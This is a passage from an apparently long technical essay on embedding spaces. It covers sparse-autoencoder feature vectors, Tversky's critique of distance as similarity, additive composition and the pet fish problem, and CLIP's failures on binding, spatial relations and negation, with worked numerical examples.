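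For search, closeness is often informative. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, studied 25 embedding models on paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation. They measured how many of their ten nearest neighbours the two texts in each pair shared, and correlated the result with the model's score on a standard benchmark. For translations, the rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.97, depending on the language. For pairs of contradictory texts, it ranged from −0.23 to 0.39. Models score well on translation benchmarks by placing matching texts close together, so the high correlations are less surprising. The contradiction test had only 90 pairs per language, but a different result is reasonable to expect there because a sentence and its denial have nearly the same topic.

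### Two vectors for each feature

A feature in a sparse autoencoder has two vectors and so two possible sets of neighbours. The decoder vector d, which writes the feature into the reconstruction, is its direction in the learned dictionary. The encoder detects the feature with a separate vector e:

weight = σ(activation · e + b),

where b is a constant and σ is a function that sets most weights to zero. The two vectors can differ because the evidence for a feature need not resemble its effect. For example, a feature might respond to the word "thank" and raise the probability that the next word is "you".

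*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. In Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 (an angle of 37°) in most layers and about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below Gemma's at every depth.

These figures don't show how many neighbours the two sets share. If every encoder vector were the matching decoder vector turned by the same 37° rotation, all the cosines would be 0.8 and the neighbours would be identical. If the differences were less regular, the neighbours could change a lot. The figures also depend on the coordinates. As Yao and colleagues explain, a stretch that multiplies one coordinate of a writing vector by 3 must divide the same coordinate of a detecting vector by 3, just as with films and users. If e and d are both (1, 1), their cosine is 1, but the stretch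 changes them to (⅓, 1) and (3, 1), whose cosine is 0.6.

Liu and Deng also compared the encoder vectors with the model's input words and the decoder vectors with its output words, and counted how many features had closest words that formed a coherent group. In Llama's early layers, many encoder vectors passed this test, but almost no decoder vectors did. The share of encoder vectors that passed was negligible from about a third of the way through the model, while more than half of the decoder vectors passed by the last layer. Looking only at decoder vectors would therefore have missed most of the early features that respond to recognisable words.

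Researchers differ on which vector to use for a feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) takes the decoder vector as what a feature represents and counts features as redundant if their decoder vectors are nearly identical. Liu and Deng treat a feature as the pair of encoder and decoder vectors. The choice should depend on what the name is for. A name meant to predict when a feature becomes active should be compared with the encoder vectors, and one meant to predict the effect of removing the feature should be compared with the decoder vectors.

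### Tversky's objection

All these proposals assume that some distance is the right one. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that no distance could fit human judgements of similarity. Any distance is symmetric, so x is as far from y as y is from x. But people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. They also prefer to say "an ellipse is like a circle" rather than "a circle is like an ellipse", putting the less prominent item first.

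A distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). In Tversky's counterexample, Jamaica resembles Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba resembles the Soviet Union because both are communist, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union are not similar at all.

He proposed comparing lists of features instead:

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, the features that only the first item has count more heavily against the similarity. Suppose the two countries share four features, and that people can think of two more for North Korea and five more for China. With θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1.2 − 1 = 1.8, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.4 = 0.6.

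The case against the triangle inequality is weaker than the case against symmetry. Similarity ratings have to be converted into distances, and whether the inequality holds depends on the conversion. For example, distances of 1, 1 and 3 violate it, but adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 4, which satisfy it and keep the same order. An adjustment that keeps the order can't remove an asymmetry, because unequal distances stay unequal.

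Defenders of geometric accounts reply that people change the weights of the dimensions from one comparison to the next. In the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, objects are points in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or temperature. A property such as "red" is a convex region, so anything between two red points is also red. Similarity decreases with distance, but the context determines how much each dimension counts. For example, suppose Jamaica is at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and the Soviet Union at (1, 1), where the first coordinate is location and the second is politics. Jamaica and Cuba coincide if only location counts, and Cuba and the Soviet Union coincide if only politics counts. The triangle inequality holds for any fixed weights and fails only when they change between comparisons.

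The same reply can explain the asymmetry if the country named second sets the weights. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky instead keeps the distance symmetric and attributes the asymmetry to a separate bias towards more prominent items. Tversky also found that people's judgements depend on the other options. When they were asked which country was most similar to Austria, the most common choice changed from Sweden to Hungary after Norway replaced Poland in the list.

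As with the weighted label distances earlier, weights fitted after the fact prove little. The reply is convincing only if something other than the judgement itself, such as the task or the other options, predicts the weights. Even then, accepting the reply means giving up one fixed distance. Changing the weights is the same as stretching the axes of the film model, so a set of descriptions that fits human judgements in one context may not fit them in another.

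### Stating the distance and the use

Some properties survive more changes of coordinates than others. Yao and colleagues recommend that researchers state which changes they regard as harmless and report only what survives them. The table applies this check to several measures of faithfulness, for labels that always have two parts:

| Change to all the vectors | Euclidean distances | Cosines | Euclidean neighbours | Exact additive composition |
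|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate about the origin | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply by one positive number | All scaled equally | Same | Same | Same |
| Move the origin | Same | Can change | Same | Same |
| Stretch one axis | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |

Stretching an axis can also change the fraction of variance explained. In the earlier example of four objects, labels that gave only the colour scored 0.9. Multiplying the size coordinate by 3 lowers the score of the same labels to 0.5.

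A description's intended use determines which changes to the geometry are harmless. If a search engine ranks documents by the cosine between stored vectors, descriptions for that engine should match those cosines, even if they arose arbitrarily, because they determine the results users see. If the description is meant to explain how a model computes its outputs, stretching the representation space in a way that leaves every output unchanged should not change the explanation.

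Yao and colleagues give an example from attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Each word gets a "key" vector, which the model compares with other words' "query" vectors by taking inner products. The KeyDiff method saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with one another. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works, but two versions of a model with identical outputs could have different key cosines, so KeyDiff might discard different words' keys in each. Those cosines therefore cannot explain what the two versions have in common.

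A claim of faithfulness should therefore specify the model, the vectors, the distance and the use. For example, someone can test the claim that "these names preserve the ten nearest neighbours, by cosine, of the decoder vectors at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, for predicting the effects of removing features". That claim could be true even if the same names preserve the encoder vectors' neighbours poorly.

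## When does the vector of a phrase follow from the vectors of its words?

Once someone has chosen a model and a distance, a composed label can specify a position only if some rule leads from its words to a vector. The simplest rule is addition. Its best-known example comes from word2vec, a method that researchers at Google published in 2013, which gives each word one vector based on the words that tend to appear near it:

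king − man + woman ≈ queen.

The step from "man" to "king" is nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If each of the four vectors were the sum of a part for rank and a part for sex, the two steps would be exactly equal.

The example is weaker than it looks because the usual test excludes the three words in the question as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king" itself, so some of the success comes from "queen" already lying near "king". The arithmetic also works much better for some relations, such as singular and plural, than for others, such as a whole and its parts. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that the claims made for word2vec and similar methods about composition are too strong. But they think current language models go too far the other way, because these models set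 no real limit on how much context can shift a word's meaning.

### Ideal words

Current models can produce one vector for a whole phrase, so researchers have to work out what each word contributed. *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, which introduced the "ideal words" mentioned earlier, calls a set of phrase vectors decomposable if additive composition holds exactly. Equivalently, replacing "red" with "green" must move the vector in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever the noun is.

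As with tree reconstruction error, many sets of part vectors give the same sums. The centred decomposition picks out one of them:

phrase = u₀ + u(colour) + u(object),

where u₀ is the mean of all the phrase vectors, the colour vectors add up to zero, and so do the object vectors. The ideal word for "red" is then the average of all phrases that contain "red", minus u₀. If the phrases are not exactly decomposable, these averages still give the decomposable set with the smallest average squared error.

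For example, take two colours and two objects, with made-up vectors:

| Phrase | Actual vector | Sum of ideal words and mean | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Green car | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Red house | (0, 4) | (0, 5) | (0, −1) |
| Green house | (4, 8) | (4, 7) | (0, 1) |

The mean is (2, 3). The two green phrases average (4, 4), so the ideal word for "green" is (2, 1), and "red" is (−2, −1). In the same way, "house" is (0, 3) and "car" is (0, −3). The leftovers have a squared length of 1. Guessing the mean for every phrase gives an average squared error of 15, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93.

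That score overstates how well addition predicts a phrase, because the averages include the phrases they are supposed to predict. If we had never seen "green house", our best guess would come from the word2vec arithmetic: green car − red car + red house = (4, 4). This misses the actual vector by 4, four times the leftover in the table. Guo and colleagues therefore test addition by rebuilding the vectors of attribute combinations they left out.

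"Green house" is a natural exception because it also suggests a greenhouse. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* uses an image generator to show that the noun in the prompt "a photo of a green house" influenced the meaning of "green". An ideal word depends on the phrases averaged to make it. An ideal word for "green", averaged over four kinds of object, produced houses that were green in colour. When the averaging used only "house", strengthening the vector for "green" made the pictures look more like greenhouses.

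### When addition works

The paper also derives a condition for exact addition in models such as CLIP, which matches pictures to text. In these models, the probability of a phrase and a picture occurring together is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of their vectors. Exponentials turn sums into products, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If the picture vectors span the whole space, the phrase vectors are decomposable exactly when the model treats the parts of the phrase as independent given any picture. For example, once the picture is fixed, learning that the right noun is "house" must not change the model's probabilities for the colours. With a picture of a greenhouse, it could easily make "green" more likely.

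A weaker condition is enough for choosing labels. Ideal words give the same label as the full phrases if the best colour for a picture doesn't depend on the noun and the best noun doesn't depend on the colour.

The paper tested this on two collections of labelled pictures. MIT-States has 115 adjectives and 245 nouns, and UT Zappos has 16 attributes and 12 types of shoe. CLIP labelled each picture by comparing it with the vectors of full phrases, with ideal words, or with separate captions for the real words, such as "image of a red object" and "image of a car".

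| Collection | Vectors used | Both parts correct | Adjective correct | Noun correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Full phrases | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | Full phrases | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos | Real words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

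On MIT-States, 360 ideal words identified pictures more accurately than 28,175 full phrases, even though a model that adds ideal words chooses the adjective without considering the noun. Any information in the phrase vectors beyond the sum of their ideal words did not help in this task. Both accuracies were low, so the result shows that ideal words can replace CLIP's phrase vectors, but not that either identifies the pictures well.

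Ideal words were also useful for removing unwanted associations. CLIP recognised hair colour less reliably for some combinations of hair colour and gender than for others. Averaging the label vectors over male and female versions cut the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 14.9 points to 1.6, while the best specialised method left a gap of 10.1. In a similar test with birds and backgrounds, averaging cut the gap from 39.1 to 23.3, but the specialised method cut it to 15.7. A third task used CLIP to find pictures of a particular garment from a sentence and five example photographs. Replacing the vector for a generic shirt with the vector for the particular shirt scored 37.0, where 100 would mean that the right picture always came first. A method that trained a new word for each garment scored 28.4.

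However, some of the additive structure comes from shared words rather than meaning. The vectors of phrases such as "red car" and "blue car" were roughly decomposable even in an untrained text model. The vectors of "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which have no words in common, became regularly arranged only after training. Addition was a poorer fit for idioms such as "cold shoulder".

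Addition also works well in some text-only embedding models. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) measured how close the vector for "red ball" was to several others. In models from Google and Mistral, it was closer to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" than to the vector for the sentence "ball is red-colored", but closer still to the vector for "red-colored ball". In OpenAI's large model, the sum was not clearly closer than the sentence's vector.

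### Adjectives as matrices

Addition makes "green" do the same thing to every noun. In 2010 Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed representing nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices, so that

green house = G × house,

where G is a table of numbers that turns any noun vector into a phrase vector. They computed vectors for nouns and for adjective–noun phrases from a large body of text, then fitted a matrix for each adjective. The matrices predicted the vectors of phrases left out of the fitting better than adding or multiplying the word vectors did.

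A matrix can handle the exception in the table. If "car" is (1, 0) and "house" is (0, 1), the matrix with rows (4, 4) and (0, 8) gives exactly (4, 0) for "green car" and (4, 8) for "green house". But some matrix would fit whatever vectors these two phrases had, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the rule. Testing the rule requires a third noun. If "shed" were at (0.5, 0.5), the matrix would give (4, 4) for "green shed", which might not match the phrase's actual vector. With 300 dimensions, each adjective needs 90,000 numbers instead of 300, and many example phrases to fit them.

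Also in 2010, Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata tested several simpler rules against people's ratings of how similar two phrases were. They tried adding the vectors, adding them with weights (which can give the noun more influence than the adjective), and multiplying matching coordinates. Multiplication did best when the coordinates counted how often a word appeared near other words, because it keeps only what both words share. It lost this advantage when the coordinates came from a statistical model of topics. The best rule therefore depends on how the vectors were made as well as on the language.

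### The pet fish problem

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith described a test case for any such rule. A guppy is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet, like a dog, nor a typical fish, like a trout. They used the example to criticize fuzzy set theory, which gives each item a score between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to a category. An item's score for a combined category is the lower of its scores for the parts, so a guppy that scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish can't score more than 0.5 as a pet fish.

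Smith and Osherson had relied on their own intuition for the example, so in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory* they collected ratings of 48 pictures on a ten-point scale. For pictures such as one of a brown apple, the average rating was 6.9 for the adjective ("brown"), 3.5 for the noun ("apple") and 8.5 for the phrase. Averaging the two word ratings would also give too low a figure, and multiplying degrees would give an even lower one. According to *The Guppy Effect as Interference* (2012), "pet fish" later proved to be a fairly weak example of the effect.

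Vector addition can pass this test easily. The vector (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 1 with their sum. Coecke and Lewis (2015), in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*, give a small example with invented weights for six attributes, such as "fluffy", "scaly" and "lives in house". They treat "pet" as an adjective with a simple matrix, which multiplies each attribute of the noun by its own number. Applying the other rules to the same weights gives these cosines:

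| Compared with | Goldfish | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fish | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Pet + fish | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Pet × fish, attribute by attribute | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| "Pet" as an adjective, applied to fish | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Under all three rules, a goldfish scores higher as a pet fish than as a pet or as a fish. But addition gives a dog almost as high a score as a pet fish, because its strong resemblance to a pet makes up for its weak resemblance to a fish. The adjective gives the best results, but Coecke and Lewis built it by adding up the vectors for dog, cat and goldfish, so it already included the expected answer. Leaving goldfish out of that sum lowers the goldfish's score to 0.60 and raises the dog's to 0.82.

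*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) represents a concept as a subspace, such as a plane through the origin, and "A and B" as the overlap of two subspaces. A broad concept can then contain a narrower one, which single vectors can't express. But this brings back the original problem, because the overlap lies inside both subspaces, so no item can fit it better than it fits either concept. That is right for membership, since every pet fish is a fish, but wrong for typicality, since an item can be more typical of the combined concept than of either concept alone.

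### Replies to the problem

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what the guppy example refutes. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, attribute much of the problem to fuzzy logic. If they are right, prototypes (summaries of a category's usual properties) might still combine under a better rule.

*Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) proposed such a rule, in which the adjective changes only the relevant attribute of the noun. The prototype for "apple" has 30 votes for colour, 25 for red and 5 for green. "Brown" moves all 30 votes to brown and doubles the importance of colour. When scored with Tversky's comparison of shared and distinctive features, a brown apple gets about −54 as an apple and 66 as a brown apple. A red apple gets 21 as an apple and 66 as a red apple. The smaller increase for the red apple matches the finding that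 unlikely adjectives have a larger effect. The model works well for "brown", which concerns a single attribute, but "pet" affects many.

In *Compositionality and Concepts*, Hampton (2017) instead pools the features of both concepts, which is close to adding vectors. Suppose "sport" and "game" each have three features, and an activity needs two of the three to qualify. If a sport that is also a game needs four of the six, an activity with three sport features and one game feature qualifies for the combination without being a game. People make this kind of judgement. In one of Hampton's experiments, 36 people classified 43 activities. Four weeks later, they accepted 54% of the activities they had called sports but not games as "sports which are games" or "games which are sports".

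Pooling predicts most of the pattern but not all of it. A feature's importance to the separate concepts correlated at about 0.8 with its importance to the combination. But people also said that pet birds live in cages and talk, which they had not said of pets or birds in general, and they dropped "cuddly". *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) calls the added properties emergent and the dropped ones cancelled. No sum of the two words' vectors can supply information about cages if neither vector contains any.

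Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, conclude that concepts cannot be prototypes. They argue that concepts must combine systematically for us to understand new phrases, and that prototypes fail to combine this way even in trivial cases. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, concede that prototypes are not strictly compositional but maintain that they can still explain how we understand new phrases.

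Another reply is that words change each other before they combine. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) treats "pet fish" as the concept "pet" in a state altered by the context "fish". Language models similarly adjust each word's vector according to the words around it. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested vector addition on words that models split into two pieces. The sum of the pieces' vectors generally matched the whole word's vector better when the model had processed the pieces together, although the size and pattern of the gain differed between model families. However, a model that processes the pieces together has already done some of the combining before the vectors are added.

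Emergent properties are less of a problem for labelling than for theories of concepts. A reader who has seen pet birds knows that they often live in cages, and a model that reads the whole phrase can use similar knowledge. The phrase "pet bird" may therefore determine a vector even when the separate vectors for "pet" and "bird" do not.

### Does generalization require addition?

Exceptions like these raise the question of how much additive structure a model needs in order to handle new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under certain conditions it must be exact. The model's vectors stay fixed, and simple linear classifiers learn to read each concept, such as colour or size, from a limited set of combinations. Uselis and colleagues impose three requirements:

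- **Divisibility:** the space has room for every combination of concept values.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all the others.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The proof covers concepts with two values and a standard form of training. Ten such concepts have 1,024 combinations. The permitted training sets can be all sets of 513 combinations, or all sets of 11 that consist of one starting combination and the ten others that each change a single concept. In either case, every vector must be the sum of one part per concept, and the change from switching one concept must be at right angles to the change from switching any other. Conversely, vectors with this structure meet the requirements.

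Stability is the demanding requirement. Suppose small red is at (0, 0), small blue at (3, 0), large red at (1, 3) and large blue at (4, 3). Addition is exact, but the steps for colour and size are not at right angles. Suppose we train a colour classifier on three of the objects by drawing the line that leaves the widest gap between red and blue. It classifies the fourth object correctly whichever one we leave out, and so does a size classifier trained the same way. But the colour boundary is at x = 1.5 if we leave out large red and at x = 2.5 if we leave out small blue, so the probabilities change and stability fails. If we moved large blue very slightly, addition would no longer be exact, but every classifier would still be correct. Correct answers on new combinations therefore don't require exact addition or right angles, at least in this small case. Uselis and colleagues call stability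 an idealization that may hold only approximately, and leave a weaker version for future work.

They also measured how closely current image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families fit the prediction, using pictures with known attributes. The score was the fraction of variance that a sum of parts explained, after whitening and after discarding directions the classifiers didn't use. Trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the pictures. A sum of parts therefore left about half of the variance unexplained, even in the directions most relevant to the concepts.

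The steps for different concepts were closer to right angles, with an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. The number of dimensions may explain some of this. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on 30 models and found that the learned directions were closer to right angles in models with more dimensions. The models' raw embeddings showed no such trend.

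To test generalization, Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. In all three main image datasets, models that fitted addition better were also more accurate on the new combinations. The untrained model scored lowest on both measures. These results agree with the theory, but better training could improve both scores without one causing the other. The theory also assumes that only the classifiers are retrained, whereas in practice developers train the image model itself, usually once and on a single dataset.

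## Which composed meanings can a single vector not hold?

Exact addition can't record which word goes with which. "Red cube and blue sphere" contains the same main words as "blue cube and red sphere", so if a phrase's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, both phrases get

red + cube + blue + sphere.

The missing information is the link between an attribute and the object that has it, which researchers call binding. More dimensions or better word vectors wouldn't help, because the two sums are identical whatever the vectors are.

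CLIP, which matches pictures to text, behaves much as if it worked this way. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave it pictures of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP scored the correct caption higher 56% of the time for simple coloured shapes, and 51% and 50% for two sets of computer-generated scenes with animals.

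### A proof that CLIP must fail

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training could fix this. They consider any model that turns each picture and each caption into one vector of length 1 and scores a match by cosine similarity. An ideal model of this kind would have to meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Content | A picture of a cube and a sphere scores higher with "cube" than with "cone". Two pictures of the same object in different colours are closer than pictures of different objects. |
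| Binding | A red cube scores higher with "red" than a blue cube does. Swapping the colours of two objects changes the picture's vector. |
| Spatial relations | Moving an object changes the vector. Pictures that share a location or relation are closer than pictures that don't. |
| Negation | "Not a cat" is far from "cat" and from pictures of cats. "Not a cat" and "not a dog" are closer than "cat" and "dog", because many pictures fit both negated captions. |

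Kang and colleagues conclude that a space that meets the content condition can't meet any of the others. For binding, the argument has two steps. They first look for the best vector for a picture of a cube and a sphere, which they take to be the one that maximises its total similarity to "cube" and "sphere" minus its total similarity to every other object. If the vectors of all the objects add up to zero, the answer is the sum of the cube and sphere vectors, rescaled to length 1. Next, they assume that colouring an object red shifts its vector slightly towards the caption "red", by the same amount for any object that is neutral about colour. The vector for a red cube and a blue sphere is then proportional to

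cube + sphere + p × red + q × blue,

where p and q are small numbers. The vector for a blue cube and a red sphere is exactly the same.

The weak point is the first step. The conditions are inequalities, and a vector can satisfy an inequality without maximising anything. Suppose that cube, sphere, red and blue each have an axis, and that a fifth axis marks the pairing:

red cube, blue sphere: (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1)

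blue cube, red sphere: (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.1)

These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.992, so swapping the colours changes the vector. Both have a similarity of 0.63 with "cube" and 0 with "cone", which has its own axis. A red cube alone, at (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.8 with a blue cube and 0 with a plain sphere. It is also more similar to "red" than the blue cube is. In this small world, every inequality about objects and colours holds.

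The margin doesn't have to be tiny either. If the captions use the same coordinates as the pictures, the correct caption scores 1 and the swapped one 0.992. Raising the pairing coordinate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the swapped caption's score to 0.82, while the score with "cube" falls only from 0.63 to 0.60.

Kang and colleagues tested departures from their formula by adding random noise to the colour shift, and the similarity between the two pairings stayed at about 1. But their condition requires only a similarity below 1, and random noise is not the same as a component that marks the pairing. The assumption that the object vectors add up to zero is also doubtful. It holds if they are spread evenly around the origin, but a hundred unit vectors at right angles to one another add up to a vector of length 10.

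The other two proofs use the same kind of maximum. In the spatial one, picture 1 shares its locations with picture 2 and its relation with picture 3, so the part of its vector that records the layout should have a positive inner product with both of theirs. Kang and colleagues add the vectors of the captions that fit a picture and subtract those of the captions that don't. With two captions for the locations and one for the relation, all at right angles to each other, the three layouts become (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The inner product of the first and third is −1, which contradicts the requirement that it be positive. If we leave out the captions that don't fit instead of subtracting them, the layouts are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the first has a positive inner product with both of the others.

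For negation, the maximum puts "not a cat" exactly opposite pictures of cats. "Not a cat" and "not a dog" are then as far apart as "cat" and "dog", which breaks the last condition. A spare axis solves this too:

| Item | Cat axis | Dog axis | Spare axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cat | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picture of a dog | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Cat" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dog" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Not a cat" | −1 | 0 | 1 |
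| "Not a dog" | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The caption "not a cat" has a cosine similarity of −0.32 with the picture of a cat and 0.32 with the picture of a dog. "Not a cat" and "not a dog" have a similarity of 0.5, compared with 0 for "cat" and "dog".

So the proofs show what would go wrong if a model placed every picture and caption at these particular maxima. They don't rule out a suitable space, and CLIP's failures need another explanation.

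### Where CLIP keeps the pairing

Koishigarina and colleagues tested the image and text halves of the model separately. For each kind of object, such as a cube, they trained a linear classifier to read the object's colour or other attribute from the vector of a two-object scene. On combinations of attribute and object that were absent from training, the classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time for pictures and 99% to 100% for captions.

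They compare these figures with random guessing, which would score 12% or 25% depending on the dataset. That baseline is too easy to beat, because a vector that listed both colours without pairing them would narrow the choice to two. They also trained encoders to recognise attributes without pairing them, which gives a better comparison. Classifiers using those encoders' vectors reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. CLIP's vectors therefore contain the pairing, at least in simple artificial scenes.

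The picture and caption vectors can both contain the pairing and still fail to match, because an inner product multiplies only corresponding coordinates. If the picture encoder recorded the pairing in the fifth coordinate and the caption encoder in the sixth, the pairing would contribute nothing to the score. A linear map that moved the captions' sixth coordinate to the fifth would fix the problem without retraining either encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear map of this kind on the caption vectors, using correct and swapped captions. It improved binding on three benchmarks of real photographs, which is evidence against Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projecting CLIP's vectors could not help.

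### Keeping more than one vector

Kang and colleagues' own repair gives up the single vector. CLIP computes a vector for each small patch of a picture and each piece of a caption before it produces its two final vectors. Their method, dense cosine similarity maps, keeps all of these and works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every piece of the caption and every patch, which gives a table of 30 rows and 197 columns.
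2. Replace the rows for words such as "above" or "not", which correspond to nothing visible, with fixed rows of random numbers, one for each such word.
3. Pass the table to a small neural network, which returns one score for the match.

The network never sees the picture or the words. It learns that certain patterns in the table indicate a good match, such as "red" and "cube" being active in the same patches. About 20,000 examples were enough to train it. The table compares the version trained on photographs with the CLIP model underneath it:

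| Test | CLIP | Similarity maps | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, simple shapes | 20.2% | 39.9% | 25% |
| Binding, composite pictures | 63.1% | 95.7% | 50% |
| Binding, photographs | 61.8% | 68.1% | 50% |
| Spatial relations | 30.5% | 63.7% | 25% |
| Negation | 41.5% | 48.6% | 25% |

To check whether the extra vectors mattered, Kang and colleagues trained another scoring network on the same artificial pictures but gave it only CLIP's two final vectors. It scored 25.4% on the spatial test, compared with 62.6% using the similarity maps. This is good evidence that spatial relations are hard to read from CLIP's final vectors, though one small network's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

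The method requires a system to store 197 vectors per picture instead of one. Accuracy at naming kinds of flowers also fell from 67.7% to 43.7%, although three models that generate text about pictures scored only 10% to 27% on the same test. A more basic drawback for labelling is that a caption scored this way no longer has a position in the space, so a program can compare it with a picture but can't use it to specify a point.

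### Negation as a region

"Not a cat" is true of dogs, bridges and nearly everything else, so it seems to describe a region rather than a point. In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) try to prove that no single vector can separate pictures of cats from all other pictures. They correctly show that no vector can have a clearly positive similarity with every picture in a large set of cat-free pictures that are nearly at right angles to one another. But separating the two groups doesn't require positive scores. The vector opposite "cat" scores −1 with "cat" and 0 with anything at right angles to it, so any threshold between −1 and 0 separates them.

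The paper's method is more useful than its proof. A language model splits a caption such as "a dog but not a cat" into the wanted part A and the unwanted part N, and CLIP turns each part into a vector. The cap around each vector is the set of directions whose cosine similarity with it is at least t. The target is the region inside A's cap but outside N's.

Suppose that t is 0.9, so that each cap has a radius of about 26°, and that A and N are 30° apart. Along the arc through both centres, N's cap ends 26° from N and A's cap ends 56° from N. The middle of the remaining stretch is 41° from N, or 11° beyond A on the far side. In general, the direction of the middle is

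[sin(α + θ/2) a − sin(α − θ/2) n] / sin θ,

where a and n are the two vectors, θ is the angle between them and α is the radius of a cap. The minus sign follows the paper's algorithm, since its printed equation has a plus.

The final score is the cosine similarity between the picture and this middle direction. The region is only used to choose a better single vector, so the results show how much a single vector can do. On a test with four captions per picture, CLIP's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 66.3%. When the correct caption was negated, accuracy rose from 6.6% to 71.8%. With the version of CLIP that Kang and colleagues used, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues reached 68.1%, compared with 48.6% for the similarity maps.

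Some of the improvement comes from the language model, which has to interpret "not" before CLIP receives any input. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on small samples from two of the test datasets but left CLIP unchanged. Accuracy also rose less for negated captions of videos, from 15.6% to 34.0%.

Moreira and colleagues represent concepts as subspaces and define "everything else" more literally. Their subspace for "not A" contains all directions at right angles to the subspace for A. If "cat" is the first axis of a plane, a picture with a vector (x₁, x₂) of length 1 scores x₁² for "cat" and x₂² for "not a cat". Things at right angles to "cat" all get the full score of 1 for "not a cat", however little they have in common.

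In practice, each concept A is a matrix P that projects vectors onto A's subspace, and "not A" is the identity matrix minus P. The similarity of two concepts is the sum of the products of their matrices' matching entries, which is the ordinary inner product of the two matrices unrolled into vectors. A search program can therefore still treat each concept as a single vector, though a 128-by-128 matrix makes that vector 16,384 numbers long.

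Moreira and colleagues compared subspaces with ordinary vectors on 600 pairs of a sentence and a combined claim. In one pair, the sentence describes children eating on a picnic blanket, and the claim is that people are eating and are not sitting directly on the grass. The researchers measured the probability that a claim that follows from its sentence scores higher than one that doesn't, which is 50% by chance. For claims with a negated part, subspaces reached 90% to 96% and ordinary vectors 49% to 69%. The test put ordinary vectors at a disadvantage, because the researchers formed their negated claims by subtraction and then scored them with a classifier trained only on vectors of whole sentences. A classifier trained on subtracted vectors might have done better.

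### How many dimensions do exact answers need?

All of these repairs use extra numbers for a pairing axis, a table of patches or a matrix. In *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, Quigley (2026) works out how many dimensions a given set of descriptions needs. Suppose each word, such as "red", has one fixed formula that takes an item's vector and returns exactly 1 if the word applies and exactly 0 if it doesn't. A linear formula only multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, while an affine formula may also add a constant.

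Write a table with a column for each item and a row for each word, then add a row of ones:

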